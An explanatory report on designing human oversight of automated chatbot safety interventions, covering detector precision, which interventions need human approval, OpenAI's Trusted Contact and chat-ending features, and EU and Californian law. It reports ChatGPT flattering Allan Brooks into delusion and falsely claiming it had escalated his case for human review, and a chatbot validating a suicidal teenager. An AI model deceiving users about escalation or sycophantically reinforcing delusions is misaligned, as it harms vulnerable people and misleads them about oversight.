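# Designing human oversight of automated AI safety interventions

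## What automated safety interventions are and where people come in

An automated safety intervention is a step an AI service takes after its software scores a conversation or action as dangerous. Companies that run chatbots use such software to look for signs of suicide risk, planned violence and other harms, and the response can range from softening the chatbot's reply to notifying the police. People build the software, read the cases it picks out, and approve or reverse the response. They should also find out whether the interventions helped.

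### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over some 300 hours and more than a million words of conversation. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that Brooks held them for about three weeks before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free.

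Brooks then tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and, a few hours later, that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Both claims were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see any flags raised internally. OpenAI confirmed this to him by email. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and asked it to escalate his case to the Trust & Safety or legal team. OpenAI first sent instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him, and then general advice about the chatbot's tendency to make things up.

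Adler also ran the transcripts through some of OpenAI's own detectors, which the company had published earlier in 2025 as part of a research project with MIT. A detector is an automated system, such as a classifier or a language model, that scores conversations or actions for risk. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that these detectors marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

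Adler produced those figures by running the tools after the event. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them, so it remains unclear whether there were any alerts to read in May 2025. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That could mean that the tools were running and nobody acted on the results, or that they were not in use. OpenAI's researchers had also built them for a different purpose. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used the original set to produce statistics on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. They tested each classifier against only a small set of internal examples and cautioned against treating the results as precise descriptions of individual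 exchanges.

Even if the tools had been running live and had raised an alert at every one of those messages, Brooks could have gone on believing that the world's survival was up to him. An alert is a case that the detector marks as risky, and by itself it changes nothing for the person concerned. Brooks needed a meaningful intervention, which is one that fits the case, reaches someone who can act in time, and can be expected to reduce harm. A trained person reading the exchange in its first week might have provided one, as might a prompt to start a fresh chat, which is one of Adler's suggestions.

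### From detector to outcome

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how cases move through its system. The process starts with detectors, which include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and software that matches files against known harmful material. When a detector's score passes a threshold, it raises an alert. A reviewer, meaning a trained person who reads alerted cases and decides or recommends what happens next, then looks at the content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or escalate it, which means passing it to someone inside the organisation with more expertise or authority. Escalated cases go through a structured risk assessment, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

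An intervention may follow. The outcome is what happens afterward to the person or to anyone they might have hurt. A company sees its own interventions in full but may never learn the outcome.

This process probably would not have caught Brooks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published three months after his experience, described human review for users who were planning to harm others. OpenAI also acknowledged that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm and that ChatGPT might fail to recognise other kinds of distress, such as a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep. Brooks was not threatening anyone, so a detector that measured flattery could have flagged him thousands of times without his case meeting the criteria for human review.

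The list below orders the interventions roughly from mildest to most serious. The details about ChatGPT come from the two OpenAI statements above and from *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI's list of enforcement measures.

1. A softer reply. The chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, tries to calm the exchange or suggests a break.
2. A refusal. The chatbot declines a request, or a classifier blocks the answer before the user sees it.
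3. A helpline message. ChatGPT refers users in the United States to the 988 crisis line and users in the United Kingdom to Samaritans.
4. An ended chat. The service closes the conversation, though the user can usually begin another.
5. A suspension. The company limits or closes the account. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts, and it accepts appeals.
6. A notice to a parent or friend. OpenAI may alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's when its system and its reviewers detect possible acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a similar option for adults, who can name a trusted contact.
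7. A report to the police. OpenAI makes one when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025 it was not reporting self-harm cases, and gave privacy as the reason.

The measures are ordered by how much each intrudes on someone's life, which is a poor guide to how useful they are. Many of the mild measures involve no alert or reviewer, because OpenAI trains the behaviour into the model. When OpenAI tested summaries that carry safety-relevant context into a conversation, safe responses from its GPT-5.5 Instant model improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These tests measured the model's replies but not what users did afterwards.

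A chatbot can refer a user to helplines many times without getting them help in time. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI, defending a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that the chatbot had also validated everything Raine said and given him instructions.

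*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from a wider set of cases. It examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of such cases. Many participants went through repeated crises while chatting, which led the researchers to doubt that giving out phone numbers works. They suggest instead that crisis responders read flagged chats and join the conversation directly. The sample contains only people who came to harm, so it cannot show how many others called a helpline and recovered.

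### Alerts when danger is rare

Four measures describe how well a detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases on which the detector raises an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises one. Precision is the share of alerts raised on dangerous cases.

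Santa Clara University cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's then about 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people a week. The estimate rests on automated analysis, and Moore and colleagues advise caution about proportions produced by language models. It is still a realistic enough base rate for an illustration in which a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate screens one million users, and the 0.07% are treated as the dangerous cases.

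| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| No alert | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds nine in ten of the people it should find. Yet its precision is 630 divided by 10,623, or about 6%, so a reviewer would read some seventeen cases for each real one. In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

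precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is very small, false alarms on harmless cases make up most of the denominator. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while holding sensitivity at 90% would raise precision to about 39%. In practice, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also tends to miss more of the dangerous cases.

The same arithmetic shows why the number of alerts is a poor measure of how common the danger is. If the danger became ten times rarer, with 70 people at risk per million instead of 700, the detector would still raise about 10,060 alerts, only 5% fewer than before.

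It also limits what we can conclude from the Brooks transcripts. Adler ran the detectors on a conversation he already knew was harmful, so a high rate of flags there is evidence of their sensitivity but doesn't show their false-positive rate. Chatbots also agree with people in ordinary conversations, and a company would need to know how often the detectors flag those before it could send their alerts to human readers.

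### Approving and supervising

People can oversee this process in two ways. In the first, which engineers often call having a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. For example, the detector raises an alert, but the account stays open unless a reviewer reads the case and decides to close it. In the second, usually called having a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop an action, reverse it or change the settings.

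When the person is busy or absent, a service that requires approval does nothing and a user in danger has to wait, while a supervised service keeps acting, even when it is wrong. One company can use both arrangements. OpenAI's classifiers automatically block certain replies, and its staff adjust the thresholds when they find that the classifiers have missed harmful content, whereas its trained reviewers assess flagged accounts in context.

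Neither arrangement guarantees that the person makes a difference. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. It argues that such a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The person must have causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome. If a reviewer can annotate a case but cannot message the user, restrict the account or reach a colleague who can do so, the reviewer has only what the researchers call "pseudo-options". The researchers' examples include a stop button that does not work.

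The person must also have epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to see which action would reduce it. A single message in which ChatGPT praises one of Brooks's ideas would look harmless. The danger lay in the pattern over weeks, which a reviewer could see only with the longer history and some knowledge of how delusions develop.

Self-control is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove it, as can a job uneventful enough that an ordinary person's attention drifts.

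Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests, such as the user's privacy. Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring people to explain their decisions may sharpen their attention, but that people who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it. Habit can have a similar effect through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the other evidence.

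The four conditions are a definition drawn from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much knowledge or power is enough for a given job remains an open question. Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that the first two conditions are linked. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash. These results show how people perceive their role, but not whether giving them a real choice would prevent more crashes.

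The other two conditions depend heavily on how an organisation arranges the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, split into two exercises of 41. That left under 15 seconds for each answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and concerned exam marking, but a reviewer with a long queue of chats faces much the same problem.

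### The oversight cycle

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) describes the work of oversight as a cycle of four steps. Overseers monitor what the system is doing, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and intervene if they choose to. The effects of the intervention then inform the next round of monitoring.

Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention works only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action would address the risk. Oversight seems to have failed at two points in Brooks's case. During the conversations, the transcripts contained the warning signs, but apparently nobody was looking. Afterwards, he supplied the information himself, in plain language and more than once, and the failure came in assessing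 it.

The cycle also runs at more than one level. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which deals with individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A good proposal can stall at the systemic level even when the monitoring has gone well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, after the MIT project, OpenAI's safety researchers proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The proposal was not taken up until months later, after reports of severe effects on users.

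Under the framework, oversight is judged by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which counting alerts or completed reviews cannot establish. The framework was tried out in planning exercises on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which did not measure whether anyone came to less harm. In the hiring exercise, writing down who was responsible for what exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

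Dividing the work between detectors and people creates a problem that older industries faced first. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the routine parts of a job leaves the human operator with the hardest parts and takes away the daily practice that would prepare them for those parts. Chat review is vulnerable to the same problem. Detectors handle the obvious cases, and reviewers get the ambiguous ones, such as a threat that may be fiction or a grand theory that may be a harmless hobby. Reviewers who seldom read ordinary conversations may also lose their sense of what one looks like.

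## Deciding which interventions need a human decision

A company has to choose which interventions should wait for a person, because reviewers are few and the cases that reach them are hard. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If that group had to approve every helpline message, most would arrive too late to help.

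In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, experts disagree about whether there must always be a human in the loop. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman says yes, because nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. Nicholas Jacobson, whose trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot used human monitoring, would base the level of oversight on the evidence that a tool is safe. Daniel Barron would decide task by task, comparing the software with how people do the same job. Hank Greely would require a human until the evidence shows that the AI does at least as well alone, and would leave the burden of proof with those promoting the AI.

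Barron, Greely and Kleinman were discussing AI that provides care, which is a different job from flagging danger. Barron's approach still works well for flagging, because a single alert can trigger several actions, some much more serious than others. Greely's rule is a sensible default for doubtful cases. Kleinman's reason supports having people evaluate the results, but it is a weaker argument for having someone approve each helpline message.

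### A sorting procedure

The procedure below places each intervention in one of three groups. An automatic intervention happens on the detector's score alone, and staff later check only a sample of cases. An intervention that is automatic with later review also happens immediately, but a person reads the case within a set time and can undo the intervention. A held intervention happens only if a person approves it.

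1. Describe the action exactly, including who will see it and how long it will last. "Suspension" could mean an hour or for good.
2. Check for disclosure. If the action tells anyone outside the company something about the user, hold it, because nobody can take the information back.
3. Judge the severity of a mistake by imagining the worst plausible false alarm. Losing one chat is a nuisance for most people, while losing an account may cost someone their work.
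4. Check reversibility. Ask whether the company can restore what the user lost, and how soon. Hold any action whose mistakes would be both serious and lasting.
5. Ask whether context could change the meaning. If a fuller history or a fictional purpose could make the same words harmless, and a mistake would cost the user more than a moment's annoyance, a person should read the case before or soon after the action.
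6. Estimate the time available. If an action ought to be held but the danger may not wait, look for a milder action that can go ahead immediately.

Whatever raises no concern at steps 2 to 5 can be automatic.

Some algebra makes the trade-off clearer. Let *p* be the detector's precision, *B* the good that an action does in a real case and *C* the harm it does in a false alarm. Suppose that a reviewer stops a share *q* of the false alarms but also wrongly stops a share *m* of the real cases, and that the delay destroys a share *d* of the benefit in the rest. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, holding the action is better than acting at once when

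(1 − *p*)*qC* > *p*[1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)]*B*.

Severity, permanence and disclosure raise *C*, and urgency raises *d*. Where context matters, *q* depends on whether the reviewer can see enough of it to recognise the detector's mistakes.

The illustrative detector from the first section had a precision of about 6%. With that detector, and with *q* at 80%, *m* at 10% and *d* at 20%, holding a notice to a relative is worthwhile if a mistaken notice does more than about one forty-fifth as much harm as a justified one does good. At 90% precision, the mistaken notice would have to do more than three times as much harm as the justified one does good. There is less reason to hold a helpline message at either precision, because a false alarm does almost no harm and much of the benefit comes from speed.

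These inputs are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. The comparison also adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. A user whose family receives a mistaken warning gains nothing from correct warnings about other users. This is a reason to hold every disclosure for a human decision, even when the detector is good.

The table applies the tests to the interventions listed in the first section. It divides suspension into a temporary pause and a lasting ban because the tests give different results for them.

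| Intervention | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Tells a third party? | Time available | Does context matter? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer reply | Slight | Yes | No | Seconds | A little | Automatic |
| Refusal | Usually slight | Yes, the user can rephrase | No | Seconds | Often | Automatic |
| Helpline message | Slight | Yes | No | Seconds | A little | Automatic |
| Ended chat | Moderate | Mostly, the user can start another | No | Minutes | Yes | Automatic with later review |
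| Temporary pause | Moderate, or serious in a crisis | Access returns, lost time does not | Not unless a parent receives an alert | Minutes to hours | Yes | Automatic with later review |
| Lasting suspension or ban | Serious | Partly, on appeal | No | Hours, if a pause is in place | Yes | Held |
| Notice to a parent or friend | Serious | No | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes | Held |
| Report to the police | Very serious | No | Yes | Minutes to hours | Yes | Held |

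Some of these placements are debatable. Refusing to tell a user how to treat an overdose can do harm, so a company might send refusals on medical questions for later review, though reviewing every refusal would be impractical. The last two rows are the most difficult because a mistake is permanent and a delay may be fatal. Step 6 helps in these cases because the chatbot can give an emergency number immediately while a reviewer decides whether to contact anyone else.

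A held action also needs a rule for when no reviewer is free. Without that rule, the case sits in the queue and the company has in effect decided to do nothing. The rule might bring in an on-call reviewer after a fixed number of minutes, or repeat the milder intervention.

An intervention can change groups as evidence comes in. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that human intervention in an automated process should be the exception, and that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system that needs it repeatedly. One of his examples is software that predicts when an industrial pump will fail. Such systems often give false alarms when they are new, so a person should check each warning before ordering a repair. For chatbots, this suggests that a new intervention should wait for human approval at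 first and run automatically only if reviewers seldom find mistakes. If reviewers keep restoring accounts that the software paused, the company should fix the detector or start requiring approval before each pause.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that began rolling out on 7 May 2026. An adult user can name someone for OpenAI to notify if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. Some of the feature's actions are automatic, and one waits for a human decision.

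**Enrolment.** The user chooses one adult as their contact in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. If they decline, the user can ask someone else. Either side can end the arrangement at any time. This lets the user control who might learn of a crisis, and nobody becomes a contact without agreeing to it. The user also decides in advance which relative would help and which would make things worse, which a reviewer could hardly judge from a chat log. However, the feature does nothing for people who never open the settings, and a user can remove the contact in the middle of a crisis.

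Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. Because software screens conversations first, staff can leave most of them unread, which protects the privacy of users whose chats raise no alert. The monitoring is narrow, so a user who has grandiose delusions but never mentions self-harm would not trigger an alert.

**Notice to the user.** ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The user can then speak to the contact first, in their own words. ChatGPT gives this notice before any reviewer has seen the case, so a false alarm still results in an awkward message for the user. The warning could also lead a user who dreads the notification to remove the contact, switch to another chatbot or become less candid.

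A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation and decides whether it may be a serious safety concern. OpenAI says that every notification goes through this review before it is sent, and that it tries to finish in under an hour. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on how often the team meets that target. The review guards against false alarms, which would needlessly disclose the user's situation and frighten the contact. An hour could be far too long for someone in immediate danger, so it matters that ChatGPT continues to recommend hotlines and emergency services in the meantime.

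If the reviewers confirm the concern, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app notification. It gives the general reason for the alert, encourages the contact to check in and links to expert guidance on difficult conversations. It includes no transcript or details of the chat, which limits the harm from a mistaken alert and protects the user's privacy even when the alert is correct. But it gives the contact little information for judging whether to call that night or wait until the weekend.

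Trusted Contact goes further than OpenAI's 2025 policy of not referring self-harm cases to police, but not as far as a therapist must. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) pointed out that a human therapist would have had a duty to report a client who was a danger to herself. But a therapist knows the client and has professional training, while OpenAI's reviewers have a flagged conversation and an hour to review it. It is therefore reasonable for them to send less information, and only to someone the user has chosen.

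OpenAI developed the feature with clinicians and suicide-prevention organisations. Its announcement quotes the head of the American Psychological Association on social connection as a protective factor during distress. That supports the general idea of involving a friend, but the announcement includes no results showing that a notification leads the friend to call or that the call helps.

### Ending chats without a reviewer

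On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a much more automatic intervention. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when any user, adult or teenager, appears to be fixating on violence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, adds that ChatGPT can also do this when there are signs that a user wants to seriously harm another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats for these reasons, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company expected to start rolling out the new safeguards within weeks.

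Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the announcement in detail and mentions no human check before OpenAI ends a chat or pauses an account. It also notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs or give the number of chats ended and accounts paused. OpenAI did say in the announcement that it was working with mental health and violence-prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier.

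| | Trusted Contact | Ended chats and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Adults who enrol | All users |
| Concern | Self-harm | Violence towards others |
| Who learns of it | The chosen contact | The user |
| Person decides first | Yes, before the contact hears | None mentioned |
| Effect of a mistake | Private information reaches someone else | The user loses a chat or temporary access |

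There is a good case for acting at once here. If a chatbot is helping someone rehearse an attack, each further reply may make things worse, and a reviewer who arrives an hour later cannot undo the replies. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Ending the chat helps because a new one starts without the accumulated history. Automation is also better for privacy, because no stranger has to read the conversation before the software acts. People also make mistakes. Robert Levenson, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences discussion, points to fatigue and lapses in attention, and argues for comparing the rate of terrible events under human and automated care instead of reacting to each event under automation.

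The main argument against automatically ending chats about violence is that such talk is ambiguous. OpenAI lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons for raising the subject, alongside dangerous ones. A crime novelist, someone studying genocide and a woman describing an abusive husband might all return to it daily, which could look like fixation. Someone in real distress may also take the sudden end of a chat as a rejection. They may switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would then no longer be able to monitor a person it had reason to worry about.

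Requiring several ended chats before a pause gives innocent users less protection than it seems to, because the same error can repeat. If a novelist brings the same manuscript to each chat, a detector that misread it once will probably misread it again, so the second and third alerts add little new evidence. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be about one in a million if each chat had an independent 1% risk, but it is higher when the chats share a manuscript. A reviewer who looked at the case after the first ended chat could stop the error from repeating.

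Pauses also come close to a disclosure when the user is a teenager. In July 2026 OpenAI extended its parental notifications to cover linked teen accounts that it had deactivated over violent threats or acts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is now working on notifications for pauses too. A pause that automatically sends a message to a parent is no longer private or mostly reversible. A company could keep the pause automatic but hold the message for human review, as Trusted Contact does.

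Ending a chat automatically seems defensible if the user can appeal, the closing message offers a way to get help, and a person reads the case soon afterwards. The argument for pausing an account without review is weaker because, by the time ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats, OpenAI has usually had time to have someone review them.

### What the law requires

Four laws affect these choices, and they involve people at different points. Two European laws already apply, the start date of a third has been postponed, and a Californian law requires reporting but not a reviewer.

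**Article 22 of the GDPR**, the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

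SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, it argued in effect that the banks made the lending decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where lenders "draw strongly" on it, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* puts it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the involvement of bank staff rarely changed the outcome.

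Guidelines from European data protection authorities similarly require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

By this reasoning, a chatbot company's bans may still fall under Article 22 if a reviewer approves nearly every ban the detector proposes. This extends the judgment, which concerned a score that one company passed to another. It is also unclear which interventions affect users significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Softening a reply surely does not, and ending a single chat probably does not. Closing an account that someone depends on for work might, as might notifying a relative.

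The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the package's two parts had diverged sharply by June 2026, after negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part in May. A company should plan around the existing wording unless the EU amends it.

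The EU's **Digital Services Act** governs online services, and its rules for online platforms have applied since February 2024. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about decisions such as account suspensions. Under paragraph 6, the platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and may not rely on automated means alone. The first decision can be fully automatic, so this process fits the "automatic with later review" group, except that the user has to request the review.

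OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* confirms that users can challenge certain moderation decisions in this way. It is less clear how far the duty covers private conversations, because the law defines online platforms as services that make information available to the public. Article 20 does not list notifying a trusted contact among the decisions users can challenge, so they may have no right to complain about the most sensitive disclosures. The cover letter also explains that OpenAI counts warnings as service suspensions, so a reader who saw only the totals could mistake many warnings for many people losing access.

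**EU AI Act, Article 14.** This article is the most detailed about what overseers need. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
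- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it; and
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum uses. The rule shows how seriously lawmakers treat a mistaken identification, and a company might apply the same rule to the gravest decisions it holds for human review.

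Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given include late technical standards and slow national preparations. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary chatbot's self-harm detector does not obviously fall into any high-risk category, so for most of the interventions in the table, Article 14 is better read as a model than as a binding rule.

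The AI Act is a model with some gaps. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. Telling reviewers about automation bias will not help much if they have fifteen seconds per case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that ordinary compliance testing is poorly suited to a requirement that oversight be effective. For example, it is easier for an inspector to check whether a stop button works than whether a tired person would press it.

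California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. The law does not require a person to read the conversation or approve the referral, so an automatic helpline message can satisfy the referral requirement.

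From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referral notifications they sent in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The number won't show whether anyone called. A company could double it by lowering its detector's threshold, and with a detector like the one in the first section, most of the extra messages would go to people who were in no danger.

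### Green's objection

A company could follow all of this and have a trained person review every serious intervention before it takes effect. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, argues that such arrangements can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful.

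Green argues that the policies give false reassurance, because the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. People tend to defer to automated advice and often make mistakes when they overrule it. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks it. When the system does harm, blame can fall on the front-line worker instead of on those who chose and built it.

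He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an organisation can change. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions support this, since a reviewer with more time, better information and real authority should do better than one without them. This is reasonable, but a company still has to meet Green's demand for evidence by showing that its own reviewers catch mistakes.

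A second reply is that Article 14 of the AI Act treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that persist after the system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. On paper, then, a human check cannot excuse a system that fails those requirements. It is less clear whether regulators can enforce this, because effective oversight is hard to test.

The third reply is that a welfare office that gives up an algorithm can usually return to having officials decide, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no manual version to return to. Removing the reviewer from Trusted Contact would leave either unchecked notices or none. Green could fairly answer that the company should send none until it has shown that its notices help. That answer has some force for notices to relatives, where a mistake can't be undone, but much less for a helpline message,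 because the chatbot will go on talking to people in crisis whether or not the company builds the safeguard.

Green's objection is strongest when a company has a few hurried people review thousands of doubtful alerts and calls the result human oversight. Holding only the most serious interventions for a human decision reduces that danger, because each reviewer has fewer decisions to make and more time for each. It does not improve the detector, however, and a company that relies on its reviewers to make up for a poor detector is doing what Green warned about.

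## Using expert review while the system is being built

A reviewer sees only the cases that the detector flags, and which cases it flags depends on choices people made months earlier. Experts such as clinicians and threat-assessment specialists can influence those choices while they are still easy to change.

### Seven decisions before release

| Decision | What the experts receive | What they produce | What goes wrong if they arrive late |
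|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the harm | Anonymised chats, complaints and a list of possible interventions | A description of the harm, its signs and what to exclude | The detector looks for whatever was easy to count |
| Writing the labelling guide | The definition and a pile of borderline cases | Rules with worked examples | Labellers invent their own rules, and someone must redo the work |
| Labelling cases | The guide, and conversations with enough history | A label and a reason from each expert separately | The detector learns from lay guesses |
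| Writing model answers | Difficult messages and the limits of what the service can do | Replies for the chatbot to imitate | Training has already rewarded replies that sound kind but do harm |
| Choosing acceptable error rates | Estimates of missed cases and false alarms at several settings, with samples of each | A limit on each error for each intervention | Engineers choose by convenience |
| Testing before release | A working version and cases it has not met | Grades and a list of failures | Users discover the failures |
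| Approving release | Test results and unresolved objections | Approval, refusal or conditions | The launch date is already public |

Each decision depends on the ones above it, so a mistake in the definition affects all the others. The mistake is also hard to notice, because a company will normally test its detector on cases labelled under the same definition. A detector built to find threats could pass every such test and still miss someone like Allan Brooks. A clinician asked to define the harm in his case might have started with what was happening to him, such as lost sleep or a growing sense of mission, and treated ChatGPT's flattery as a supporting sign.

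The labelling guide turns the definition into rules for specific cases, such as a suicide note written by a character in a novel, or a wish not to wake up from a user who mentions no plan. Someone also has to decide how long a warning sign stays relevant. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), clinicians advised the company on when the software should write the safety summaries described in the first section, how much earlier conversation might matter and how long the model should take it into account.

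Model answers include the chatbot's replies, the message written for users when a chat ends, and the notice written for worried parents. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) credits members of the advisory council with shaping the tone of the company's notices to parents.

Setting acceptable error rates requires both clinical and engineering knowledge. An engineer can estimate how many additional dangerous cases a more sensitive setting would find, and how many additional harmless ones it would flag. A clinician can judge how much harm a missed case might do and whether an unnecessary helpline message would bother anyone. The acceptable error rates should differ between interventions because some false alarms do more harm than others. The final threshold also depends on how many alerts the reviewers have time to read.

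### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a five-step process for improving how ChatGPT handles mental health crises and emotional dependence.

1. Define the problem by mapping the types of harm.
2. Begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts.
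4. Reduce the risk by retraining the model and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and repeat the work where necessary.

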